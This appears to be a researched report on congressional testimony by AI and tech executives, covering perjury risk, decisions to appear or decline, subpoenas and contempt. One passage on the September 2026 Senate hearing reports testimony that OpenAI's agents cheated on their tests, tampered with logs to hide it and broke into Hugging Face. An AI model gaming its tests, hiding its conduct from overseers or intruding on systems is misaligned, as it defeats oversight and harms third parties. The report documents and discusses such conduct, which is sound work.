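Vague questions caused trouble in a recent case over testimony to Congress. In October 2026 prosecutors charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with lying to the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 about what they knew of the bureau's inquiries into Hunter Biden, the former president's son. Floris had been asked about the Hunter Biden "investigation", but there had been several. When her lawyer asked which one her answer was about, the FBI agent on the stand said it was "probably" the criminal one in Baltimore, according to CBS News' *Defense lawyers seek to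 poke holes in DOJ's case against ex-FBI officials*. A senator who asked an AI developer about "the test" would create the same ambiguity, since these companies run thousands of tests.

### How rarely prosecutors bring a case

"The Perjury Paradox" (2007), by P.J. Meitl, a former congressional aide who became a federal prosecutor, found six convictions for lying to Congress in about sixty years. The Daily Signal's *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress* cites that figure. Hot Air (2016), a conservative blog, quotes Meitl as saying that "lying to Congress has become accepted". He explains that violations are hard to prove, the statutes offer strong defences, there is little political will to enforce them, and witnesses and their lawyers have learned that prosecutions are extremely rare.

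At least five more people have pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial since then. Roll Call's *Cohen Among Select Few Charged With Lying to Congress* (2018) mentions the baseball player Miguel Tejada, who pleaded guilty to lying in an inquiry into drugs in the sport. Holland & Knight's *Political Operative Indicted for Lying to Congress* adds a political consultant and Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who admitted to false statements about a property project in Russia. The operative in the title is Roger Stone, a Trump adviser whom a jury convicted in 2019 and Trump later pardoned. Bowser is the fifth. Adding Meitl's six makes about eleven convictions in some eighty years, although he may have counted differently. None of the five was a company head answering for the safety of its products. Four of their convictions rested on section 1001, which applies whether or not the witness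 is under oath.

Prosecutors have also lost such cases. Roger Clemens, another baseball player, denied under oath that he had used performance-enhancing drugs. His first trial ended in a mistrial, and the jury at his second trial in 2012 acquitted him on all counts. Verdict (2013) put the cost to the government at several million dollars.

Congress cannot itself prosecute a witness for lying. It can only refer the witness to the Justice Department, which is free to do nothing. Co-Equal, an organisation that helps Congress with oversight, found 183 people and organisations that committees or members had referred since 1922, 46 of them for perjury. The department later indicted 37% of the 183. That figure is not directly comparable with Meitl's six because it covers referrals for all kinds of crime. Co-Equal could also find only referrals that had left a public trace, and lawmakers send many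 as letters that stay private, so the full rate may well be lower.

Since 2025 the Justice Department under Trump has become more willing to bring such charges against people he regards as opponents. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted the former FBI director James Comey for making a false statement to the Senate and obstructing its proceeding. He allegedly lied by standing by earlier testimony that he had not authorised leaks to the press, according to CBS News' *A grand jury charged Comey with 2 criminal counts*. A judge dismissed the indictment because of how the administration had appointed the prosecutor. Two of the three judges who heard the government's appeal a year later seemed to agree with her (Foretek, 2026, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). In September 2026 a lawyer for John Brennan, a former CIA director, said Brennan was the target of another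 inquiry into false statements to Congress (WLRN, 2026, *Ex-CIA chief issued subpoena in Trump 'grand conspiracy' investigation, lawyer says*).

The case against Floris and Benavides lasted less than two weeks. In the complaint, summarised in KJZZ's *Ex-FBI employees charged with lying to Congress over Hunter Biden inquiries* (2026), prosecutors argued that the alleged lies were material because they let the pair "escape" further questions. But FBI agents had not interviewed any congressional staff with direct knowledge of the testimony. KJZZ's *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge dismissed the charges on 2 November and called the prosecution "weaponization". Prosecutors can still ask a grand jury for an indictment.

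So charges have become more common, but the new cases have not yet produced a conviction. For an AI executive, the risk of prosecution probably depends more on who runs the Justice Department than on whether the testimony was sworn. That risk also outlasts the current administration, because prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge. A lie told to Congress in December 2026 could be charged until December 2031, nearly three years into the next presidential term.

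### The tobacco executives, 1994

The best-known sworn testimony by company heads came on 14 April 1994, when the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, had called them before his House subcommittee on health. William Campbell of Philip Morris called the session "theater bordering on circus". Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* lists all seven executives and reproduces part of the hearing. Under pressure, they agreed to give members their animal studies, internal memoranda and other data, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and one who withheld material he called proprietary was threatened with a subpoena.

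Members of Congress then tried to get the Justice Department to act on the testimony. In a letter published by PBS, Representative Marty Meehan wrote that evidence uncovered since the hearing strongly suggested that company witnesses had committed perjury. By July 1995 the department had confirmed that a grand jury in Washington would consider perjury charges, Waxman told the House (*Tobacco and America's Youth*, Congressional Record, 1995). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry* reported that a year later the investigation had widened to whether executives had systematically misled Congress and government agencies, and that about a dozen employees had received subpoenas.

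None of the seven tobacco executives was indicted over the testimony. PBS reported that prosecutors gave up on perjury charges because of the difficulty of prosecuting anyone for a "belief". The executives had testified about their beliefs, so the government would have had to prove what each man actually believed, and evidence that nicotine is addictive would not have been enough. In September 1999 the Justice Department sued the companies in civil court to recover health care costs and announced that it had no criminal investigation of the industry pending. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in that case that the companies had conspired to lie about the risks of smoking (CancerNetwork, *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*).

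AI executives frequently talk about what they believe, often for good reason, because much about their models is uncertain. "We believe the model is safe to release" is similar in form to what the tobacco executives said, and prosecutors would find it just as hard to charge. By contrast, "We finished the containment test before release" is a statement of fact that prosecutors could check against a log.

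### Whether it matters

Most of this history supports the view that the oath is largely ceremonial. Convictions are very rare, opinions and clever evasions carry little legal risk, and section 1001 already makes it a crime to lie in a congressional investigation, even without an oath. Those who value the oath reply that it affects what witnesses say, and what others can do with the answers, before any prosecutor is involved.

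One of their arguments is that a company's lawyers will check its chief executive's facts before he testifies under oath, and may catch a false answer before he gives it. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Depositions in Congressional Investigations* (1999) makes a modest version of the point, that an oath puts witnesses on notice of how much weight the committee attaches to their words. This is plausible, but companies' lawyers worry about more than oaths. Bopp and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies in congressional inquiries, urge clients to take advice early and review every written reply with care, because federal agencies had begun punishing people and companies for misinforming Congress even when they had cooperated voluntarily. Lawyers can also help a witness prepare an answer that is literally true but misleading, as Bronston's was.

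A second argument for the oath is that sworn testimony leaves a record anyone can quote, but this is mostly because hearings are public. People were still quoting the tobacco executives decades after the perjury inquiry, and they also quote Altman's "disastrous" from 2025, which was unsworn.

There is a stronger argument that the oath helps other enforcers. Waxman's hearing led to a perjury inquiry that grew into a wider investigation of the industry, although the civil case the government won rested on far more evidence than that morning's testimony. The oath also affects how earlier statements can be used in federal trials. If a witness contradicts something he said earlier, the jury can treat the earlier statement as proof of the facts, provided he made it under penalty of perjury at a hearing or similar proceeding. Otherwise, the other side can generally use it only to attack his credibility.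 This rule matters more for a former employee than for a chief executive, because courts usually admit what a chief executive says on the company's behalf as evidence against the company anyway. It would also matter more for an engineer who tells senators that she saw the security alerts and later, in a lawsuit between other parties, testifies that she did not.

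## How a company decides to appear, send someone else or decline

A company that has not been subpoenaed can legally decline an invitation to testify. Its executives and lawyers decide whether anyone will speak for the company, who that will be, and what else to offer a committee that wanted more. They seldom explain the decision, and when they do, a spokesperson usually gives a polite sentence or two. Most accounts of their motives therefore come from legislators and journalists, who infer them from the timing.

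### Reasons to appear

A hearing lets a company argue about the rules it will have to follow. Altman did so in May 2025 before a largely friendly and deferential audience, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). Legislators sometimes use this opportunity to persuade a witness to appear. When Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, invited Huang to a hearing in June 2026, she noted, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), that he could use it to explain Nvidia's views on export controls, but he declined.

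Companies acknowledge that they want to influence legislation. But an executive who can meet senators privately doesn't need to testify to do that, and a hearing is probably more useful to a company without that access.

No company says that it testifies to improve its reputation, so that motive has to be inferred. It is plausible for Anthropic, which sent a witness to the House in December 2025 to discuss the Chinese hacking campaign that had used its Claude models. The witness, Logan Graham, said that Anthropic had published a report on the campaign because transparency was "a fundamental value" for the company. He also made clear that the hackers had misused Claude and had not broken into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic had discovered the campaign, and no one else on the panel could describe it first-hand.

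Declining can also hurt a reputation, since legislators tend to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pulled out of a hearing on chip sales to China, the Banking Committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, called his withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling", according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*.

The idea that companies appear in order to avoid a subpoena is also an inference, though the timing supports it better. The New York council's Speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened them with one. A company that volunteers can negotiate the date, the subjects and the choice of witness, and it loses much of that leverage once a subpoena names a witness. Volunteering also avoids headlines about a subpoena.

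When a company stays away from a hearing, its critics are left to describe its products. In September 2025 Sen. Josh Hawley held a Senate hearing on the harm AI chatbots do to children. A month earlier he had opened an investigation into reports that Meta's chatbots had held "romantic" conversations with children, and Mark Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *ICYMI*. Parents testified about ChatGPT as well. Two days later Hawley demanded documents from OpenAI's Sam Altman and told him that the company's products were responsible for grave harm to children (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*, 2025). An executive at the hearing might have softened Hawley's response, but probably could not have said anything to bereaved or frightened parents that would have stopped him from asking for documents.

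### Reasons to stay away

Anything a chief executive tells a committee can be used in a lawsuit. As Liu reported, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed its suit over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September 2026, the day before Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. The plaintiffs would have wanted a sworn answer about when OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents misbehaving. OpenAI has not given the suit as its reason for staying away. The suit can't be the reason if Altman had already declined before it was filed, although the company's lawyers may well have expected one. Hawley's inquiry posed a similar risk, because he had demanded documents by 1 October and his staff could have checked anything Altman said on 30 September against them.

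Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because a witness can refuse a single question, or offer to answer it in private, and still attend. Neither OpenAI's statement about Altman nor Huang's letter to Warren, as the press reported them, mentioned secrets. Developers do have things they should not discuss in public. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had held back one of the models, Mythos Preview, from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

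Executives also seem to avoid hearings about their own company's failures, though none has said so. Altman appeared in 2023 and 2025, when senators wanted to hear about the whole industry, but declined in 2026, after the chair had called his company's conduct "reckless". Zuckerberg skipped a hearing held by a senator who was investigating Meta. The exception is Anthropic's appearance in December 2025, but the company had uncovered the misuse under discussion itself, and the members who invited it were sympathetic. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and executives are busy.

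Companies would rather avoid a public hearing like Huang's on 3 December 2026, which came two days after his closed House interview. Senators of both parties attacked him for more than three hours, and Hawley, who watched but is not on the committee, called it "a disaster", according to AP coverage carried by WHDH.

It is less clear that investors minded. Nvidia's shares dropped when trading opened that day, then recovered while Huang was speaking. They were down less than 0.5% when the hearing closed shortly after 1 p.m. They had lost more than a quarter of their value, over $1.3 trillion, in the previous month, but that month also included a scandal, Huang's resignation and his return.

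Economists use event studies to separate such influences. They estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market, subtract that from its actual movement in a short window around the event, and check whether the difference exceeds the share's ordinary daily variation. Averaging the difference over many hearings would show whether testifying tends to lower a company's share price, which a single morning cannot show. Investors had known since 20 November that Huang would testify, so part of any effect may have come earlier. The recovery during the hearing is weak evidence that they had expected something worse.

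### Altman's refusal, September 2026

Hawley said publicly that he had invited Altman to the 30 September hearing and that Altman had declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company had received the invitation on Friday, five days before the hearing. This was the closest the company came to giving a reason. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers, and looked forward to working with Hawley on safety legislation. OpenAI did not publicly propose another date or another witness.

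Five days was short notice, and because written testimony was due a day before the hearing, Altman's staff would have had only until Tuesday to prepare it. The House committee that invited Anthropic in 2025 gave three weeks' notice. But OpenAI had known about Hawley's investigation since 9 September, and it could have sent someone who already knew the incident well. It did send a witness to New York on 5 October, after the council there threatened a subpoena.

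The other explanation is that OpenAI had little to fear from declining. Before the hearing, Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) concluded from the company's delays in answering House members that it was unlikely to comply with Hawley's demand for documents either. The article described his investigation as a "mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. The politics of that week fit this explanation. On 29 September AI executives met privately with President Trump and Speaker Johnson and signed the White House's safety pledge, and the president has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation of AI.

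OpenAI's absence did put it at a disadvantage in the hearing. All five witnesses came from outside the company, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI researcher. Painter of METR testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He called the break-in at Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Nobody from OpenAI was there to dispute this, add to it or explain what the company had done about it.

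On policy, however, two Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, made OpenAI's case for it. They argued that the US must keep innovating to avoid falling behind China, much as the executives had in May 2025.

Hawley doesn't appear to have subpoenaed Altman afterwards. His main response was a bill, which he had announced in a *Washington Post* article the day before the hearing. It would make companies liable for harm done by agents they designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of committing crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

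At the hearing, Hawley also attacked AI executives who were calling for regulation while supporting measures that he said would exempt their companies from antitrust law and give them a part in writing the rules. His answer was "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This was discouraging for OpenAI, which had just offered to work with him on legislation. But Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, and a bill with little support from the senator's own party may not worry the company much.

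### Sending someone else

The letter inviting Amodei to the House hearing of 17 December 2025 asked him personally to testify and to confirm by 3 December. But the House Homeland Security Committee's accompanying announcement of 26 November, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), asked only for "representatives from each company", which made it easy to send someone else.

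Anthropic sent Graham instead of Amodei. Graham runs its Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's most advanced models could do in the wrong hands. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that the presiding chair, Andy Ogles, swore in all four witnesses and introduced Graham without mentioning the change. Eddy Zervigon, the chief executive of Quantum XChange, a much smaller firm, came himself.

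Graham was arguably the better witness on that subject. He could describe each step of the campaign, in which a human operator gave Claude a list of targets and Claude scouted them in parallel, then used other companies' software to search for weaknesses. He estimated that the hackers had automated 80 to 90% of work that people used to do. Amodei could have repeated the estimate but probably couldn't have explained it as well.

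The table shows whom developers sent to four hearings. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the witnesses for the June hearing, and Ya Libnan lists those for the New York hearing.

| Hearing | Developer | Witness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Homeland Security, 17 December 2025 | Anthropic | Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team |
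| House Homeland Security, 17 December 2025 | Google | Royal Hansen | Vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | Google | Sandra Joyce | Vice president for threat intelligence |
| Hawley's subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody | Altman declined |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Anthropic | Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team |
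| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Google | Alice Friend | Director of AI and emerging technology policy |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Meta | Shane Cahill | AI policy director for legislation |

Google seems to match the witness to the subject. It sent security executives to hearings on cybersecurity and a policy director to a council considering several AI bills. Anthropic sent the same researcher both times.

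A witness may be unable to answer when members ask about a decision she had no part in. In New York, council members raised a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer replied that she hadn't been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. That may have been true, but it left the question unanswered. Menin also asked the panel about Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. Dwyer, who could defend her chief executive's position but not say what he had meant, said that some risks were clearly unacceptable and that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible.

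In a US civil lawsuit, a company that receives a deposition notice on particular topics must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person with what the company knows. A company that receives an ordinary invitation to a hearing has no such duty, so it could send an honest witness who knows very little, with almost no risk of perjury. There is no evidence that any developer has chosen a witness for this reason, and policy staff are an obvious choice anyway because their job is to talk to legislators.

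A second witness does not always help the company either. Nvidia's general counsel testified to House members on 2 December, the day between Huang's closed interview and his public hearing, and AP described the general counsel's account as contradictory.

A company can also leave testimony to an industry body. The witnesses on 4 June 2026 included Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded to work on safety. Someone in his position can explain general industry practice, but a senator who wants to know about one company's June security alerts would have to ask that company.

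Testifying remotely helps witnesses who are far away or have busy schedules. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified to the New York council by video, five days after Kokotajlo had testified in person in Washington. A company witness could do the same where a committee allows it, though members may find it harder to press someone on a screen, and they cannot see who else is in the room with the witness.

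### Answering without a hearing

Private meetings are the most common alternative. On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno. He told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. He mainly discussed OpenAI's upcoming models. The "dozens of meetings" the company cited in September may have covered the incident in much more depth, but outsiders cannot tell.

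Briefings by technical staff are probably more informative. After the April session for House Homeland Security staff, Graham and a policy colleague, Josh Tilstra, led a closed briefing on Mythos for House members. Someone who attended told CyberScoop that members asked whether the federal government was using the model and how the US could keep its lead in computing power. Ogles, who missed the briefing, still planned a hearing related to Mythos, so briefing members privately may only postpone public questions.

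A letter gives the company more control than a hearing, because lawyers can review every line and nobody can interrupt. When OpenAI's August reply left gaps, Greg Casar could only write again.

A company can also publish a report or let outsiders write one. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining what its agents had done. METR accepted no payment. MeriTalk reported that the researchers concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not review how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, and that the investigators could not rule out errors in their analysis, which relied partly on AI.

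These complaints about scope are reasonable. But Hawley based much of his accusation of recklessness on METR's assessment. By letting the researchers in, OpenAI had given its critics material to use against it, which a company that wanted only to protect itself would not have done.

### Huang's refusal and return

Nvidia supplies chips and is not a frontier AI developer, so Huang's case shows only how an executive's choice can change under pressure.

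Senator Elizabeth Warren invited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, to the Senate Banking Committee's hearing of 11 June 2026, "AI and the American Dream", to ask about Nvidia's business in China and its attitude to export controls. Huang replied that he would be "unable to attend", gave no further reason, and offered to receive her or any other member at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, according to Bell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines invitation to testify*. People Matters' *Nvidia CEO declines Senate hearing on AI leadership and export controls* reports that NBC News could find no record that he had ever testified to Congress.

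Warren answered that if he had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a trip to Beijing with Trump, he could find time for Congress. The month after the hearing, she complained that he was having a private dinner with Republican senators. He had also met Senate Republicans without any Democrats the previous December, when she accused him of lobbying to kill the bipartisan GAIN AI Act. Refusing brought him some bad publicity, but he could still meet the senators he wanted to see.

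That changed in November, when the New York Times reported that Huang had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he does not believe she was an intelligence asset. In the same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Huang resigned on 12 November. By the next day the Senate Banking Committee had asked him to testify in December or face a subpoena (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). Three House chairs had also threatened to subpoena him.

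He gave way within about a week. On 20 November an aide to Scott announced that Huang would testify in public, and by then Huang had also agreed to the closed House interview on 1 December, according to The Korea Times' *Former Nvidia CEO Huang agreed to testify at public US Senate hearing*. His spokesperson declined to comment on the hearing. Three days after the announcement, with Trump's backing, Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive, and he held that post when he testified.

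The June invitation came from the ranking member, who could not issue a subpoena on her own, while the November one came from the chair and carried a threat. The November invitation also concerned Huang's own conduct, so he could hardly send a vice president. The scandal and the threat arrived within days of each other, so it is impossible to say which moved him. A threat alone is not always enough, since SpaceXAI stayed away from the New York hearing even after the council served its subpoena.

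Appearing did not end the matter for Huang either. On the afternoon of his public testimony, Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats had chosen that week as majority leader for the next Congress, wrote that the day was "just the start".

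## What US legislators can do when a company declines

When a company declines an invitation, the committee's chair can ask again, criticise the company in public, or hold the hearing without it. The next steps are formal. The chair can get a subpoena authorised, serve it, and then ask the whole chamber to hold the witness in contempt. Chairs rarely go that far, because each step takes more time and votes than the last, and because technology executives have usually agreed to testify once a subpoena looked likely. Neither chamber has ever held the head of a major technology firm in contempt.

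| Hearing | What the committee did | Time | Did the person come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence, 5 September 2018 | Left an empty chair for Larry Page of Alphabet, Google's parent company | 97 days from the hearing until Google's chief executive testified elsewhere | No, but Sundar Pichai went to a House committee on 11 December |
| House antitrust subcommittee, 29 July 2020 | Threatened on 1 May to subpoena Jeff Bezos of Amazon | 89 days | Yes |
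| Senate Commerce, 28 October 2020 | Voted on 1 October to authorise three subpoenas | 27 days | Yes, all three, before service |
| Senate Judiciary, 31 January 2024 | Announced subpoenas to the heads of X, Snap and Discord on 20 November 2023 | 72 days | Yes, all three |
| Hawley's hearing on chatbots, 16 September 2025 | Went ahead without Meta | None | No |
| Senate Banking, due on 17 December 2026 | Voted on 3 December to subpoena Howard Lutnick if he stays away | 14 days, if he keeps the date | He has promised to |

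### Asking again, in public

The second request to Amazon in 2020 worked because it came with a believable threat. The House Judiciary Committee was investigating competition in digital markets. In 2019 an Amazon lawyer had told its antitrust subcommittee that the company did not use data about individual sellers to design competing products, and in April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had done so. On 1 May committee members from both parties wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. They said they expected him to testify voluntarily but reserved the right to compel him.

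Amazon first offered to send an "appropriate" executive. The members insisted on Bezos, and in mid-June the company's lawyers agreed that he would testify alongside other chief executives. He appeared by video on 29 July with the heads of Apple, Facebook and Google, his first testimony to Congress. When asked about the sellers' data, he said Amazon had a policy against using it but he could not guarantee that nobody had broken the policy.

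The House Democrats who wanted AI executives under oath in August 2026 could make no such threat. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported that Speaker Johnson's spokesman had not responded to requests for comment on the letter from Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026). According to Stanciuc, the only formal committee request at that point came from the House Homeland Security Committee, which had asked Altman on 3 August for a briefing, not testimony.

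### Holding the hearing anyway

On 5 September 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing on foreign influence campaigns on social media. Facebook sent its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and Twitter sent its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. From Google, the committee wanted Larry Page, chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, or someone of similar rank, and it rejected the company's offer of its top lawyer, Kent Walker. The committee set out a chair and a nameplate for the missing witness, and senators of both parties criticised Google during the hearing. Google posted Walker's written statement on its blog.

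Pichai met Republican lawmakers privately later that month and testified to the House Judiciary Committee in December, but the Senate Intelligence Committee never got the witness it had asked for. The empty chair probably helped persuade him to meet and testify, though House Republicans had also been pressing him over claims that Google's search results were biased against conservatives.

Meta did not testify at Hawley's hearing in September 2025. Six weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar AI companion chatbots for minors, but Zuckerberg still did not come. Hawley could not have subpoenaed him alone because he was chairing a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee. The committee's rules leave that decision to the full committee's chair and ranking member, or to a vote. OpenAI's absence a year later also ended with a bill and no testimony.

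Holding a hearing with an empty chair for the absent witness suits a committee that wants publicity for a bill it has more or less decided on, but a committee that needs facts, such as who saw a security alert, has to get the witness or the documents.

### Who can authorise a subpoena

The US Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but courts treat it as part of the power to legislate (Holland & Knight, 2026). Each chamber's rules give its committees subpoena power, and each committee decides how much of that power to delegate to its chair.

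Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, often after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Most Senate committees require the chair to get the ranking member's agreement or win a committee vote. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) reproduces the rules, including those of the committees most likely to call an AI developer.

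| Committee | Who can authorise a subpoena |
|---|---|
| House Judiciary | The chair, after showing the ranking member a draft at least a day earlier except in an emergency |
| House Energy and Commerce | The chair, who should consult the ranking member 72 hours ahead where practicable |
| House Homeland Security | The chair, who must notify the ranking member first |
| House Oversight | The chair, with no duty to consult in the subpoena rule |
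| Senate Judiciary | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| Senate Commerce | The chair, if the ranking member approves or does not object within 72 hours; otherwise a committee vote |
| Senate Banking | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a majority vote |
| Senate Homeland Security | The chair alone, normally after 72 hours' written notice to the ranking member |

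None of these rules lets a ranking member authorise a subpoena alone, so Warren could only invite Huang in June 2026. This is partly because a minority that could issue its own subpoenas could investigate on its own matters that the majority did not want examined.

Minority members can still propose a subpoena and try to win enough majority votes to pass it. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved in a House Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The motion passed 8–2 because three Republicans voted for it. Lee later signed the August 2026 letter to Johnson. To subpoena an AI developer the same way, she would have needed a committee meeting at which to offer the motion and Republicans willing to defy their chair.

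### Voting first and serving later

A committee can authorise a subpoena and then hold it back to see whether the witness will come anyway. In 2020 Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted Dorsey, Pichai and Zuckerberg to testify about Section 230. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, objected at first, so he needed a vote. She agreed once the hearing would also cover privacy and the platforms' effect on local news, and on 1 October the committee authorised the subpoenas unanimously. All three agreed to appear within days, and Wicker never had to serve the subpoenas. They testified by video on 28 October, six days before the presidential election. Many of the questions were about how the platforms had treated one party or the other.

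The most recent case concerns a cabinet member, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the limits on chip exports to China. The Banking Committee planned to question him on 10 December 2026 about its handling of Nvidia. On 1 December the Republican senator John Kennedy told reporters that Lutnick was no longer willing to appear. "I'm not the chair of the committee, but I will vote to subpoena him," he said (Hindustan Times, *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces Senate subpoena threat over Nvidia-China chip exports*). The committee then said Lutnick would appear in closed session, and on 2 December he agreed to a public hearing on 17 December.

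By then some senators doubted that Lutnick would appear, so at the end of Huang's hearing on 3 December the Republican Thom Tillis moved to authorise a subpoena in case he didn't. Lutnick had posted on social media that he was eager to testify, and Tillis joked that he would surely support the motion, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*. The motion passed by voice vote with no audible opposition. The chair, Tim Scott, can now issue the subpoena without going back to the committee (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

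Under the committee's rules, Scott and Warren could have authorised the subpoena on their own. The committee's vote made it harder for Lutnick or the White House to portray the demand as one senator's grudge, and ensured that Lutnick would gain no time by pulling out at the last minute. The same approach would work well with an AI executive who repeatedly agrees to appear and then changes the date. Scott and Warren have also said they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

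### Serving it, and witnesses abroad

A subpoena binds someone only once it has reached them. The committee chair, or a member designated by the chair or committee, signs it, and anyone the chair picks can deliver it. Company lawyers usually agree to accept it on an executive's behalf.

On 20 November 2023, Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Judiciary Committee, announced that they had subpoenaed three chief executives to testify at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord were subpoenaed after weeks of refusals. X and Discord had declined to accept service for their chief executives, and the committee asked the US Marshals Service for help. Durbin had planned the hearing for 6 December, but it took place on 31 January 2024. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew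 of TikTok came without subpoenas. At the hearing, Durbin said which witnesses had come willingly, and that Citron had accepted his subpoena only after marshals went to Discord's headquarters.

Wicker's unserved subpoenas brought three chief executives to the Senate in less than half the time the Judiciary Committee took to bring in five. But the cases are not strictly comparable, because the committee had to find a date for all five and Congress was away for part of the winter.

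Committees have much more trouble compelling testimony from people outside the United States. The House Administration Committee's rule limits its subpoenas to people and entities "within the United States". Other committees' rules contain no such express limit, but a foreign citizen living abroad can in practice ignore a subpoena. Extradition is unlikely to help, since most treaties cover only crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and the maximum for contempt of Congress is twelve months. A committee can wait for the person to visit, or it can subpoena the company's American arm for documents and a witness who lives in the country.

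This gap is modest for frontier AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI live in the United States. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lives in London, but his employer is a Californian company that a committee can subpoena. Congress has no comparable power to compel the Chinese developers of the strongest models with downloadable weights, unless they have staff or assets in the United States. Legislators in other countries have the same difficulty compelling Americans to testify, as Zuckerberg's refusals to attend foreign parliaments showed.

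### Contempt

Congress can use contempt to force someone to comply, to punish them, or to remove an obstruction (Garvey 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). It has three ways of enforcing a subpoena, which differ in how well they serve these purposes.

**Criminal contempt.** Under 2 U.S.C. 192, a witness who "willfully" ignores a congressional summons, or who appears and refuses to answer a pertinent question, commits a misdemeanour punishable by one to twelve months in jail. Under section 194, the committee reports the refusal to its chamber, and the Speaker or the president of the Senate certifies it to a US attorney, "whose duty it shall be" to bring it before a grand jury. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) notes that House rules also require the full House to authorise enforcement. The Justice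 Department has long maintained that prosecutors can still decide not to bring a case. The House referred four former Trump aides to the department after the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and it charged two of them.

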